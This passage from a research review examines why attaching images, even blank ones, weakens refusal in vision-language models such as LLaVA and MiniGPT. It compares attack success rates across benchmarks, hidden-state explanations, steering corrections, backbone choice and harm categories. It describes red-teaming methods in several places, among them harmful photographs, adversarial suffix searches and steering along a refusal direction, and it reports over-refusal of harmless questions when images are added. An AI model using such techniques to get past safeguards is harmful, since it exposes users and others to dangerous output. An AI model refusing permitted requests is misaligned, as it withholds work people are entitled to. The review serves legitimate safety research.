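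The two studies give different figures for LLaVA-7B with the same questions and photographs. Gou and colleagues' results imply that about 80% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 61.5% in Liu and colleagues' study. The most likely reason is that the studies used different judges. The gap is very large by either count.

Gou and colleagues also tested whether an image still matters when the model has a description of it and a reminder to be careful. For the questions that LLaVA-7B had answered unsafely, they replaced VLSafe's photographs with captions and told the model to answer in a harmless and ethical way. This raised the share of harmless answers across the dataset to 91.8%. When they put the photographs back and kept the captions and reminder, the share was 85.6%. The photographs still lowered the share, but by much less than they did without the captions and reminder.

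Pictures that show something harmful raise attack success rates more than blank ones do. Li and colleagues paired each HADES instruction with a real photograph of the harmful thing it mentions. LLaVA-7B's attack success rate was 68.1% with these photographs, compared with 54.1% with a blank image, and MiniGPT-4's was 23.5% compared with 8.8%. The blank image alone produced two thirds of the rise seen with the photographs in LLaVA-7B, but less than a third in MiniGPT-4.

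Wei and colleagues tested LLaVA-7B with images between these extremes. They took generated pictures that matched the HADES instructions and added noise, from a light layer to pure noise. The attack success rate rose as more of the harmful picture became visible. In a separate test, they paired the same instruction with five different pictures, and those with higher CLIP similarity to the text were more likely to get a harmful answer. An image's content therefore matters when it matches a harmful request, but among harmless images, no kind was consistently worse than another.

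*MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 32 tasks for 21 models, is the broadest study of irrelevant images. The researchers added related and unrelated images to text-only tasks and checked whether the answers changed. They report that irrelevant images caused "unstable behaviors", which could mean changes in either direction. They also found that models were more inclined to disclose private information and express cultural or ideological biases, even when the image was unrelated to the text. Irrelevant images therefore affect more than requests for help with crime or violence.

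## Why would an image with no content change the answer?

Most researchers have looked for the cause of the attachment gap in the model's hidden states, the vectors that its layers compute for each token. They usually study the hidden state of the last token before the answer, because the model uses it to compute the answer's first word. They agree that an image changes this hidden state but disagree about why the change weakens refusal.

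### Inputs with images form their own cluster

Liu and colleagues recorded the last token's hidden state at the top layer for the five versions of their questions described earlier, two with text only and three with an image. They plotted these vectors as points on a flat chart using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps as much of the variation between them as possible. In all three models, text-only inputs fell in one area and inputs with any kind of image in another, so a question with a blank image was closer to one with a photograph than to the same question on its own.

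Their explanation is that developers train the image encoder and the language model separately, so an input with an image produces hidden states unlike those in the backbone during its safety tuning. On this account, the model learned to refuse only in the region of hidden states that text inputs occupy, and the refusal does not carry over to the region where inputs with images fall.

The charts alone can't establish this. A model that can discuss pictures must represent whether it has received one, so two clusters could appear even in a VLM that refuses just as often with images. MiniGPT-4 also doesn't fit this explanation well. Its language model had no visual training, so its refusal should carry over least, yet its attachment gap on HADES was much smaller than MiniGPT-v2's. This suggests that the gap comes from something the model learns during visual training.

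Liu and colleagues also tried to reverse the shift. For each question, they measured how a meaningless image changed the hidden states and subtracted that change from the hidden states for the question with its photograph:

h_corrected = h(text, photograph) − [h(text, blank) − h(text)]

On VLSafe, this correction cut LLaVA-7B's unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2%, which suggests that most of a photograph's effect comes from a change that any image would cause. The correction worked just as well for questions with a blank image, but that result adds little evidence for this explanation. With a blank image, the first two terms cancel and leave h(text), so the model should begin its answer much as it would without an image, whatever caused the gap.

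### Does the image hide the harm?

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, propose a more specific failure, in which the image causes the model to represent a harmful request as safe. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's hidden states, to distinguish harmful from harmless inputs in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4. The harmful inputs came from MM-SafetyBench and the harmless ones from LLaVA's training data. Each input had one version with an image and one with a caption instead.

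The probes were about 90% accurate in the middle layers with captions but only about 65% accurate with pictures, where guessing would give 50%. When applied to inputs with pictures, the probes trained on captions classed about 70% of the harmful ones as safe.

They also calculated a "safe" direction, which runs from the average harmful text input to the average harmless one, and compared it with the shift that pictures caused. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. The similarity was also positive for a blank image, so even that moved the hidden states towards "safe".

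Using VLGuard and three LLaVA models, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude in *The VLLM Safety Paradox* that visual tuning leaves the backbone's safety training largely intact and that the image compromises it. In their charts, harmful and harmless instructions were clearly separate in the backbones and mostly separate in the VLMs given only text, but mixed together when images were included.

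Wei and colleagues object that this kind of evidence comes from requests with harmless wording. In MM-SafetyBench, a question about making a bomb can become "How to make this product?" beside a picture of a bomb. A model that answers may simply have failed to connect the words with the picture, which is different from missing the harm in an openly harmful request because an image was added.

This objection applies to most of Zou and colleagues' data, since they confirm that their text queries contain nothing malicious, but not to their blank-image test, which kept the harmful captions in the text. However, that test used cosine similarity, which measures the direction of a shift and not its size, so it can't show that the harmful requests moved far enough to look safe.

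Their attack results don't fit the hypothesis neatly either. LLaVA-7B answered 45.4% of MM-SafetyBench requests when they came with generated pictures and 49.2% of the text-only versions. The rate rose to about 70% when the pictures contained harmful words. If any image made harm look safe, the pictures without words should have raised the rate too, although the text-only questions are also worded differently.

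Wei and colleagues' objection applies less to Guo and colleagues' work, because VLGuard pairs harmless images with openly harmful instructions. Guo and colleagues' charts have another problem, which is that they averaged hidden states over only the text tokens for text inputs, but over text and image tokens together for inputs with images. An image adds hundreds of tokens, far more than most questions have, and LLaVA normally puts them before the question, so their hidden states cannot depend on the question. When the same image comes with a safe and a harmful instruction, the two averages would therefore be nearly identical even if the model recognised the harm perfectly.

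### Does the model recognise the harm and answer anyway?

Wei and colleagues propose that the VLM still recognises a harmful request, but that the image moves it into a state where recognition doesn't lead to refusal. They kept the harmful wording fixed and measured the shift that an image I causes for a request T at a given layer:

Δh = h(I, T) − h(T)

Much of Δh has nothing to do with refusal, because it also reflects what the picture shows. To isolate the relevant part, they averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model answered (μ_ans) and of those it refused (μ_ref), all with images, and calculated

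d = (μ_ans − μ_ref) / ‖μ_ans − μ_ref‖

This is a vector of length 1 that points from the average refused request to the average answered one. The projection

s = Δh · d

is the distance that the image moved the request in that direction. A positive s means a move towards answering, and a negative s a move towards refusing.

Dividing s by the length of Δh gives a cosine similarity, which was typically above 0.3 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.1 for harmless ones. Even at 0.3, the part along d is only 9% of the shift's squared length. The distance between Liu and colleagues' two clusters may therefore be a poor measure of how much refusal a model loses.

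The main evidence for the hypothesis is that hidden states formed separate groups for harmless requests, harmful requests the model refused, and harmful requests it answered. Linear probes distinguished these groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers of LLaVA-7B. If the image had obscured the harm, the hidden states for the harmful requests the model answered should have resembled those for harmless requests.

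But the harmless requests came from LLaVA's training data and the harmful ones from safety benchmarks, so the probes may have picked up differences in style. They could also have detected words such as "hack" without the model treating those words as a sign of harm. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites research that found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, as this hypothesis requires. It also cites a study in which changing the directions found by probes didn't affect the model's behavior, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information.

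Wei and colleagues also found that many harmful answers contain safety warnings, such as a reminder that hacking is illegal. They counted warnings by keyword, including general phrases such as "please note that" and "it is essential to". In their own example, the hacking instructions advise that "it is essential to cover your tracks", which would count as a safety warning. The answer does end with a real warning, but only after six steps of instructions, so the model may have been responding to its own text rather than to the request.

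In the graded-noise test described earlier, s and the attack success rate both rose as more of the harmful picture became visible. This helps explain why harmful pictures weaken refusal more than noise does. The test is less informative about blank images because it varied how much content the image had.

The measure is also somewhat circular. Because d is calculated by comparing answered and refused requests, answered requests will tend to lie further along it. The direction calculated from HADES also worked on other datasets, so it isn't specific to one set of questions. But some direction must separate answers from refusals under either hypothesis, since the model has to begin them with different words.

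Changing the hidden states directly gives stronger evidence. Removing the part of the shift along d cut LLaVA-7B's attack success rate on HADES from 84.9% to 12.4%, while removing an equally large part along a random direction left it at 84.2%. When the researchers added a typical shift along d to the hidden states of requests the model had refused, it answered 79.9% of them, compared with 1.6% for a random direction. Movement along d can therefore cause the model to answer or refuse, but d could represent perceived harmlessness, a weaker tendency to refuse or a mixture of the two.

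Wei and colleagues also compared three corrections to LLaVA-7B's hidden states, each based on one of the explanations. They tested the corrections on openly harmful requests with matching generated pictures. RedTeam2K is another collection of harmful requests.

| What the correction removes | HADES ASR | MM-SafetyBench ASR | RedTeam2K ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.3% | 80.6% | 39.3% |
| The shift that a blank image causes (Liu and colleagues) | 73.8% | 49.2% | 46.2% |
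| The shift towards "safe" (Zou and colleagues) | 67.2% | 44.3% | 33.0% |
| The shift along d (Wei and colleagues) | 12.2% | 12.6% | 19.0% |

If the image mainly hid the harm, removing the shift towards "safe" should have restored most refusals, but on HADES it restored few. For openly harmful requests, this favours Wei and colleagues' explanation, though the comparison is biased towards it. A correction along d should increase refusal whatever the mechanism, because d is defined as the difference between answering and refusing. Wei and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves, and Liu and colleagues' correction had worked far better in its original tests with harmless photographs. Perceived harm may matter more in some models than in others. In ShareGPT4V, removing the shift towards "safe" cut the rate on HADES from 58.1% to 26.4%.

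A cleaner test would give a model XSTest's unsafe and safe questions with and without a blank image and calculate d′. If d′ stayed the same, it would be hard to argue that the image keeps the model from recognising harm. A lower d′ would fit both hypotheses, because a model that recognised harm but no longer acted on it would also refuse unsafe and safe questions at more similar rates. Researchers could then ask the model whether each request is harmful. Zou and colleagues asked models this and found them less accurate with images, but the harm in those requests was in the images themselves.

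### Few neurons for text, no clear set for images

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual neurons behind refusals in 10 newer VLMs. A neuron here is a single number in a layer's computation. They replaced each candidate neuron's value with its average on harmless requests and checked whether the model became less likely to begin its answer with a refusal. They kept the neurons with clearly larger effects than a control group, disabled them and repeated the search twice, because other neurons can take over when the first ones are disabled.

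They found between 48 and 130 such neurons per model, with an average of 88, less than 0.01% of the total. Disabling them lowered refusal of directly harmful requests by an average of 43 points across eight image conditions, one of which had no image. The drop ranged from 87 points in Qwen3-VL-2B to 8 in Qwen3.5-9B, so in some models most refusal must depend on something else. In others, disabling the neurons mainly removed standard refusal phrases, and much of the refusal remained.

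The same kind of search with harmful pictures and a neutral request found zero to nine neurons per model. Disabling them changed refusal by at most 6.3 points on new data. Disabling the text neurons lowered refusal of neutral requests with harmful pictures by 20 points on average, so pictures seem to trigger refusals partly through those neurons.

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal of harmful text is concentrated in a few places, while refusal of harmful images is spread out. They report that removing five directions from Qwen2.5-VL's hidden states had nearly the full measured effect on text refusal, while the effect on image refusal kept growing up to 50 directions. But the full effect on text refusal was only about 5 to 7 points, so those five directions account for little of the model's refusal.

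If a small set of neurons responds mainly to words, an image could weaken refusal by making those neurons less active. That would fit either hypothesis, since the neurons might receive a weaker signal of harm or respond less to the same signal. Most of the 10 models refuse about as often with a blank image as without one, so they are poorly suited to studying the attachment gap. It would be more informative to measure these neurons in LLaVA-1.5 on the same requests with and without a blank image.

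### What about models that refuse more with an image?

An image can also raise refusal. Qwen3-VL-2B refuses more harmful requests when any image is attached. Li and colleagues suggest that images activate a "stricter safety mode", but that describes the pattern without explaining it. Zhang and colleagues found that images raise refusal in some models and lower it in others. In three commercial models where a blank image raised refusal, about three quarters of the increase remained after the researchers told the models to ignore the image.

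Wei and colleagues' hypothesis is about models failing to refuse requests they recognise as harmful, so it can't explain why a model would decline a harmless question because of a blank image. Their measure, s, could still apply because it can be negative. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) shows that strengthening a refusal direction in the hidden states of Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-v1.6 and Phi-3-Vision made them decline more questions about the same images, and suppressing it made them decline fewer. The experiment doesn't show why adding a blank image would move a model along this direction.

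Zou and colleagues' hypothesis would cover these models only if images sometimes made requests look more harmful. They did see such a shift with a defensive prompt, which told the model to check the image and the request for harm. The prompt moved the hidden states of both harmful and harmless requests towards "unsafe".

Liu and colleagues' account needs the smallest addition. An input's position outside the text region cannot by itself explain why a model refuses more, but the model's later training may determine how it behaves there. Images nearly always came with helpful answers in LLaVA's data but often came with refusals in VLGuard, and the two models that Ding and colleagues trained on VLGuard had negative attachment gaps. The presence of an image may therefore act as a learned cue that makes refusal less likely in some models and more likely in others. Researchers could test this by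 training copies of one backbone on the same images with different shares of refusals, then checking whether the attachment gap changes sign.

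## How much does the choice of language backbone matter?

According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), VLMs typically inherit their safety from the backbone and get little safety training with images. If so, an obvious way to build a safer VLM is to start from a backbone that refuses more.

A stricter backbone might produce a VLM that refuses more, and it might also lose less refusal during visual training. Either can happen without the other. For example, a backbone that refuses 95% of harmful requests and loses 30 points gives a safer VLM than one that refuses 60% and loses 10. In the comparisons that come closest to holding the visual training fixed, stricter or larger backbones mostly gave VLMs that refused more, sometimes by only a few points. There is no good evidence that these backbones lose less refusal during visual training.

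### Three backbones with the same visual training

Lee and colleagues applied the LLaVA-1.5 recipe to three 7-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different safety training. Llama-2-Chat had RLHF, Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, and Tulu-2 had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The loss in the table is the rise in text ASR, in percentage points.

| Backbone | Text ASR, backbone | Text ASR, VLM | Loss | ASR with images, VLM |
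|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 10.4% | 54.4% | 44.0 | 96.2% |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B | 11.6% | 58.7% | 47.1 | 97.3% |
| Tulu-2 7B | not reported | 64.7% | – | 95.4% |

Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna had almost the same attack success rates before visual training and similar rates afterwards, so RLHF doesn't seem to have protected Llama-2-Chat's refusals any better than imitation protected Vicuna's. The amounts of refusal they lost differ by 3 points, which is less than the 4-point discrepancy noted earlier between two figures for the Llama-2-Chat version. The Vicuna figures may come from the released LLaVA-1.5-7B.

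The VLM built on Tulu-2 answered about 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the one built on Llama-2-Chat, both on SorryBench, where most requests are direct, and on WildJailbreak's adversarial ones. We would expect this if a backbone with less safety training gives a less safe VLM. But without Tulu-2's ASR before it was built into a VLM, we can't tell whether it lost more or less refusal than Llama-2-Chat. Its loss was smaller if that ASR was above 20.7%, which is quite possible for a model without preference training.

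With images, all three VLMs had an attack success rate of at least 95%, and the one built on Tulu-2 had the lowest. When nearly every attack succeeds, a benchmark can't show whether a VLM built on one backbone retains more refusal than a VLM built on another.

The ranking on text also changed after Lee and colleagues used the same two preference datasets to safety-tune the VLMs built on Tulu-2 and Vicuna.

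| Preference data | Text ASR, Tulu-2 / Vicuna | ASR with images, Tulu-2 / Vicuna | Refusal of safe XSTest questions, Tulu-2 / Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% / 58.7% | 95.4% / 97.3% | 14.4% / 25.3% |
| SafeRLHF (text only) | 40.9% / 47.7% | 90.8% / 89.9% | 18.8% / 29.5% |
| SPA-VL (with images) | 19.5% / 33.9% | 14.0% / 21.3% | 42.0% / 57.0% |

The Tulu-2 version was less safe on text than the other version before this training, but safer after it. It also refused fewer harmless questions throughout, so general caution does not explain the reversal. One possible reason is that the training settings suited Tulu-2 better, since they mostly followed those its developers had used for preference training. If a developer plans to add safety tuning, how a backbone responds to that tuning may matter more than how much it refuses at the start.

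### Do larger backbones keep more of their refusal?

Size is easier to study because developers often release the same model at several sizes. Zong and colleagues report results for LLaVA-1.5 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained with either full fine-tuning or LoRA on either the original or the cleaned data. They used three text-only tests of harmful requests, which gives twelve comparisons. The 13B model answered fewer requests in eleven of them. In the exception, which used LoRA training and an added sentence that pushes towards compliance, the two sizes answered almost the same share of requests (82.7% and 82.3%).

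Vicuna-13B also refused more than Vicuna-7B on all three tests, so the larger LLaVA started from a backbone that refused more. Visual training widened the gap on XSTest's unsafe questions, from 4 points in the backbones to 16.5 in the fully fine-tuned VLMs, but narrowed it on AdvBench with the added sentence, from about 20 points to 4.

It is also unclear which model size loses more refusal. Measured in z-scores, LLaVA-13B lost about half as much as LLaVA-7B on XSTest's unsafe questions (0.32 against 0.68). On plain AdvBench requests it lost twice as much, though that result is based on very few answers.

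The advantage of size also appears when requests come with images. *SafeBench* (2024) has 2,300 harmful questions with matching generated images. Five language models judge each answer and can revise their verdicts after seeing each other's reasons. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (2025) uses internet memes as the images. Both test LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT), which its developers released on several backbones with largely the same visual training.

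| Backbone of LLaVA-1.6 | *SafeBench*, ASR | Memes, harmful requests refused | Memes, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 40.6% | 11.3% | 66.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.5% | 16.1% | 68.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 21.7% | 20.4% | 55.1% |

The 13B version was safer than the 7B Vicuna version on every measure, and its ASR was lower in all eight of *SafeBench*'s risk categories. LLaVA-1.5 showed a smaller difference in the same direction on the meme test, where the 7B model refused 9.6% of harmful requests and the 13B model refused 12.3%. Neither benchmark gives results for the Vicuna backbones themselves, so these figures don't show how much refusal the VLMs lost.

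*SafeBench* found the same pattern in another family, with an ASR of 55.1% for Qwen2-VL at 2 billion parameters and 36.4% at 7 billion. Size is a poor predictor of ASR across families, though. Phi-3-Vision has only 4.2 billion parameters but had the lowest ASR of any open model in the benchmark, at 1.2%.

The Mistral version refused more of the meme requests than the Vicuna version of the same size, but it also gave slightly more harmful answers. This is possible because some responses are neither refusals nor harmful. When the Mistral version did not refuse, about 82% of its answers were harmful, compared with 75% for Vicuna 7B. It also completed more of the harmful tasks (59.8% against 46.2%), so it may have been better at doing what the requests asked. A capable backbone can therefore raise the ASR without making the VLM more willing to answer, at least in studies that count only harmful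 answers.

### Why a strict backbone can show the larger loss

A vision-language model can lose only as much refusal as its backbone had. In *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?*, Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023) show how much this affects comparisons between backbones. They gave 100 harmful requests to four language models and to the language-model part of the LLaVA built on each, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the answers were harmful.

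They also ran an automated attack that uses a model's weights to search for a string of text that, when added to a request, makes the model comply. They ran this search separately on each backbone and each VLM.

| Backbone | Plain requests, backbone → VLM | Under attack, backbone → VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-v0-7B | 2% → 20% | 95% → 98% |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B | 2% → 6% | 98% → 98% |
| Vicuna-v1.5-13B | 1% → 1% | 94% → 97% |
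| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 0% → 0% | 23% → 86% |

After visual training, Llama-2-Chat's ASR under attack rose by 63 points, while no Vicuna model's rose by more than 3. The Vicuna models had little room to get worse because the attack already worked on them before visual training. Vicuna-v0-7B had resisted only 5 of the 100 attacks, so its ASR could not have risen by more than 5 points. The difference in increases therefore doesn't show that Llama-2-Chat, the strictest backbone, is the worst choice.

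Suppose visual training lowered both backbones' refusal by the same amount, one unit on the z-score scale. Llama-2-Chat's refusal rate under attack would fall from 77% to about 40%, a loss of 37 points. Vicuna-v0-7B's would fall from 5% to 0.4%, a loss of less than 5 points. The loss in percentage points would be about eight times larger for Llama-2-Chat, the stricter model.

The actual drop for Llama-2-Chat, the strictest backbone, was 1.8 on this scale, compared with at most 0.4 for the Vicuna models. It therefore probably lost more resistance to this attack, although the Vicuna estimates are very rough because they depend on a handful of refusals. Its VLM was still the strictest, resisting 14 of the 100 attacks, while the others resisted 2 or 3.

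Tu and colleagues also tried each string on the other model in the pair. None of the strings found for the Llama-2-Chat version of LLaVA worked on Llama-2-Chat itself, so the search had exploited weaknesses that the backbone did not have. With Vicuna-v1.5-7B, strings found for the VLM succeeded on 96% of requests to the backbone.

On plain requests, the pattern is the opposite. Llama-2-Chat's ASR did not rise, and Vicuna-v0-7B accounts for almost all of the average rise of 5.5 points. Vicuna-v0-7B and Vicuna-v1.5-7B both started with a 2% ASR, but the VLM built on v0 gave 20 harmful answers and the one built on v1.5 gave 6. Either the backbone or the visual training could explain this difference, because the Vicuna v1.5 models became LLaVA-1.5, while the other two became earlier versions of LLaVA, with a simpler projector and different data.

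### Why comparing released models is misleading

Most released VLMs differ in much more than their language backbone. MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA-1.5, for example, have different backbones, but they also differ in training data, training methods and prompt formats. LoRA alone made LLaVA lose more refusal, and MiniGPT-v2's developers also used LoRA, so MiniGPT-v2's backbone, Llama-2-Chat, may not be the reason for its large tuning gap.

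Pantazopoulos and colleagues chose their three VLMs partly because each connects images to the language model in a different way. All three were less safe than their backbones, and this variety makes that finding more general, but it also means that we can learn little about the effect of the backbone by comparing the three.

Comparing VLMs that share a backbone helps show how much their other differences matter. In the HADES tests with a blank image, MiniGPT-v2 and MiniGPT-4 differed by 25 points, although both use Llama-2-7B-Chat. MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA-7B, which have different backbones, differed by only 20 points.

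*SafeBench* includes another such pair, Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-V 2.6, which both use Qwen2-7B. Their ASRs on the full benchmark were 36.4% and 30.5%. The difference is modest, but with 2,300 questions it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The benchmark's developers also compared six groups of VLMs with their backbones on a smaller set of 500 questions. Every VLM except Yi-VL-6B had a higher ASR than its backbone. The developers describe Yi-6B as one of the two least safe backbones, so it may have refused little to begin with. They conclude that a VLM's safety depends on its training as well as its backbone, and that good training can make up for a weaker backbone.

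The pair sharing Qwen2-7B supports the first half of this conclusion. The second half depends on Qwen-VL, which was safer than Qwen2-VL-7B (10.4% against 36.4% on the full benchmark) even though Qwen-7B was less safe than Qwen2-7B. But, as noted earlier, Qwen-VL-Chat was not built from the chat version of Qwen-7B, and the near-zero ASR for "Qwen-7B" suggests that the benchmark tested that version. If so, the comparison does not show that visual training made Qwen-VL safer than the backbone it started from.

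They also cite Mistral-7B, InternLM2-20B and Qwen2-7B as similarly safe backbones that led to very different VLMs, but they had just named Mistral-7B as the other backbone with weaker safety training. The example works better without Mistral-7B, although the VLM built on InternLM2-20B is also much larger than either VLM built on Qwen2-7B.

Even the ranking of released models can depend on the test. Phi-3-Vision had the lowest ASR of any open model in *SafeBench*, but the highest of the four released models that Lee and colleagues tested, at 85.5% on text and 97.7% with images. The judges differed, but the most likely explanation is the difference in requests. *SafeBench* uses openly harmful questions, whereas most of the text requests that Lee and colleagues used have adversarial wording, and many of their image requests hide the harm in the picture. If so, how safe Phi-3-Vision is in practice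 depends heavily on how users phrase their requests.

Recent comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the backbone. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT refused 0.6% and 4.0% of unsafe requests with images from MM-SafetyBench, while two other open models each refused nearly half. The gap could come from the backbones, from the visual training, or from safety data that only some developers added.

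### Is it worth choosing a backbone for its refusals?

If two backbones are otherwise equally suitable, there is weak evidence for choosing the stricter one and somewhat stronger evidence for choosing the larger one. The expected benefit is modest. Using Llama-2-Chat instead of Tulu-2 lowered the VLM's text ASR by about 10 points but still left it above 50%. Training the finished VLM on VLGuard lowered the text ASR to about 1% for both the Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna versions, though with the over-refusal described earlier.

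The controlled comparisons also cover a narrow set of backbones, mostly from the Llama family, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation of their own work. None of the studies repeated its visual training enough times to show how much the outcome varies by chance.

A more direct test would start from one language model and change only its safety tuning. Researchers could take Tulu-2 with and without preference training on refusals, give both versions the same visual training in several separate runs, and measure refusal before and after. Any difference between the resulting VLMs would come from the backbone's safety tuning, not from its size, architecture or general ability.

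## Which kinds of harmful request lose the most refusal?

In the most useful breakdown, which covers six VLMs, the category with the largest rise in harmful answers differed from model to model, but self-harm had the smallest rise in all six.

A breakdown by category needs a text-only baseline for each category, because a VLM can inherit a high attack success rate from its backbone. With a blank image, for example, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 66.7% of requests about financial crime and 68.0% of those about privacy violations. Its backbone, Vicuna, gave harmful answers to 46.0% of the financial requests and 34.7% of the privacy ones, so the total rise was 21 points for financial crime and 33 for privacy.

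### Five categories with results for the backbone

These figures come from HADES, the dataset that Li and colleagues used to compare backbones with VLMs. It has 150 requests in each of five categories. GPT-4 produced 50 keywords per category and then three requests for each keyword.

The table shows, in order, the percentage of harmful answers from the backbone on text, the VLM on text, and the VLM with a blank image. The rise is the last figure minus the first, in percentage points.

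| Category | Vicuna → LLaVA-1.5-7B | Rise | Llama-2-Chat → MiniGPT-v2 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violations | 34.7 → 28.0 → 68.0 | 33.3 | 0.0 → 8.7 → 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Violence | 34.7 → 30.7 → 67.3 | 32.7 | 0.7 → 15.3 → 41.3 | 40.7 |
| Financial crime | 46.0 → 40.0 → 66.7 | 20.7 | 0.0 → 12.0 → 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Animal abuse | 17.3 → 22.0 → 38.0 | 20.7 | 0.0 → 7.3 → 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Self-harm | 12.0 → 10.0 → 30.7 | 18.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 → 16.0 | 16.0 |

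On plain text, LLaVA gave more harmful answers than Vicuna only for animal abuse (33 against 26), and chance could explain that. MiniGPT-v2 got worse on text in every category except self-harm, where it gave no harmful answers. It gave 23 for violence.

Adding the blank image made both models less safe in all five categories. In LLaVA, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by 24 points more for privacy than for animal abuse, a difference that is probably real because its margin of error is about 15 points. The ASR also rose by 13 points more for privacy than for financial crime, but the margin is similar, so that difference could be due to chance. The margins are probably somewhat wider than this, because the three requests built on each keyword are not fully independent.

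The content of the image affected the ranking less. When Li and colleagues replaced the blank image with a photograph of the harmful thing in the request, LLaVA's ASR rose by another 11 to 16 points in every category. Most of the variation between categories was therefore already present with the blank image.

The order was different for MiniGPT-4, whose total rise was largest for animal abuse (15 points) and zero for self-harm. With a blank image, Gemini Pro Vision gave the most harmful answers on financial crime (42.7%) and the fewest on self-harm (5.3%). The text-only model Gemini Pro ranked the five categories in the same order, from 13.8% for financial crime to 1.2% for self-harm. But several of Gemini Pro's percentages don't correspond to a whole number of answers out of 150, which suggests that some requests went unscored. For GPT-4V, the blank image changed the number of harmful answers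 by at most six in any category.

### How little five questions can show

Pantazopoulos and colleagues covered a wider range of subjects, including some that HADES lacks. Their eight scenarios are adult content, fraud and deception, harmful content such as harassment, high-risk government decisions, illegal activities, political campaigning, privacy violations, and unlicensed legal, financial or medical advice. They discuss their results by model and by type of prompt, and five questions per scenario are far too few to rank the scenarios.

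Suppose that a backbone gives one harmful answer to the five questions in a scenario and its VLM gives three. (These counts are invented.) The rate has tripled, from 20% to 60%. A suitable 95% confidence interval for such small samples is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 4% to 62% for one harmful answer out of five, and from 23% to 88% for three out of five. The intervals overlap from 23% to 62%, so the two models could easily have the same underlying rate.

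Overlapping intervals don't always rule out a real difference, but comparing the two models directly doesn't show one here either. If both were equally likely to give harmful answers and gave four between them, a split at least as uneven as one to three would occur about half the time. Even a split of zero to four would only just be significant by the usual test, and with eight scenarios, one could look exceptional by chance. With 150 questions per category, as in HADES, the same rates of 20% and 60% would have intervals of 14–27% and 52–68%, which don't overlap.

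The adversarial prompts don't solve this problem, because the 20 in each scenario still repeat the same five questions.

Larger benchmarks could support a better breakdown. Lee and colleagues' SorryBench figures combine all subjects, but the judge, Llama-Guard 3, checks answers against 14 categories of harm, so the flagged answers could be sorted by category without running the models again. MM-SafetyBench is less promising because Lee and colleagues' VLM had an ASR of 96.4% on it, which leaves little room for differences between scenarios, and because its questions are worded differently with and without pictures.

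### Ten categories of harmless questions

In the most detailed breakdown from 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave three commercial models harmless questions on sensitive subjects and found that adding a blank image made the models refuse more of them. This is over-refusal, so the results can't show how much refusal of harmful requests a model has lost.

The questions came from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful. Zhang and colleagues initially used the first 100 prompts in its difficult set, but the file is sorted by category, so their sample covered only deception and harassment. They then repeated the test with 30 prompts from each of the ten categories. The table gives the rise in refusals with a blank image, in percentage points, and the average is a simple mean of the three models.

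| Category | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57 | 33 | 53 | 48 |
| Deception | 80 | 43 | 13 | 45 |
| Violence | 60 | 37 | 37 | 45 |
| Privacy | 50 | 43 | 40 | 44 |
| Illegal activity | 53 | 33 | 43 | 43 |
| Self-harm | 63 | 27 | 37 | 42 |
| Sexual content | 40 | 27 | 57 | 41 |
| Harmful advice | 47 | 53 | 20 | 40 |
| Harassment | 53 | 23 | 27 | 34 |
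| Unethical conduct | 20 | 43 | 20 | 28 |

Refusal rose in all 30 cells, and 26 of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple testing, so the extra refusals are not limited to one or two subjects. Zhang and colleagues left out a fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because a blank image had not increased its refusals in the first sample.

Each model changes most in a different category. Claude's refusals of harmless questions about deception went from 6.7% to 86.7%, the largest change in the table, while Flash-Lite's rose by only 13 points. Flash-Lite's overall increase was 23 points in the first sample and 35 in the new one, probably because the first sample covered two categories in which this model changes relatively little.

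Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models share no ordering of the categories, and the correlations between the models' columns are consistent with this. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models' rises follow the same pattern across categories, and 0 would mean no relationship. The three correlations are about −0.1, −0.1 and −0.5, and with only ten categories, even −0.5 could be due to chance.

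Some of the variation within each model is probably noise too. With 30 questions, a rise of 40 points has a margin of error of about 18 points. GPT-4o mini's rises range from 23 to 53 points, which is roughly the spread we would expect if the true rise were the same in every category. Claude's and Flash-Lite's rises vary more, so the subject seems to matter for those two models.

### Does any pattern repeat?

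Privacy, violence and self-harm appear in both HADES and OR-Bench. Self-harm had the smallest total rise in harmful answers in HADES, but in Zhang and colleagues' results the average rises for the three categories are within three points of each other. In Claude, self-harm had the second-largest rise of all ten categories. The two studies measure different things in different generations of models, so these results don't contradict HADES, but they give no reason to expect a smaller rise for self-harm elsewhere.

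The data don't show safety training holding up better for violence than for less dramatic offences, such as privacy violations. In HADES, the rises for violence and privacy differ by less than a point in both LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2, and the average rises in over-refusal are also almost the same.

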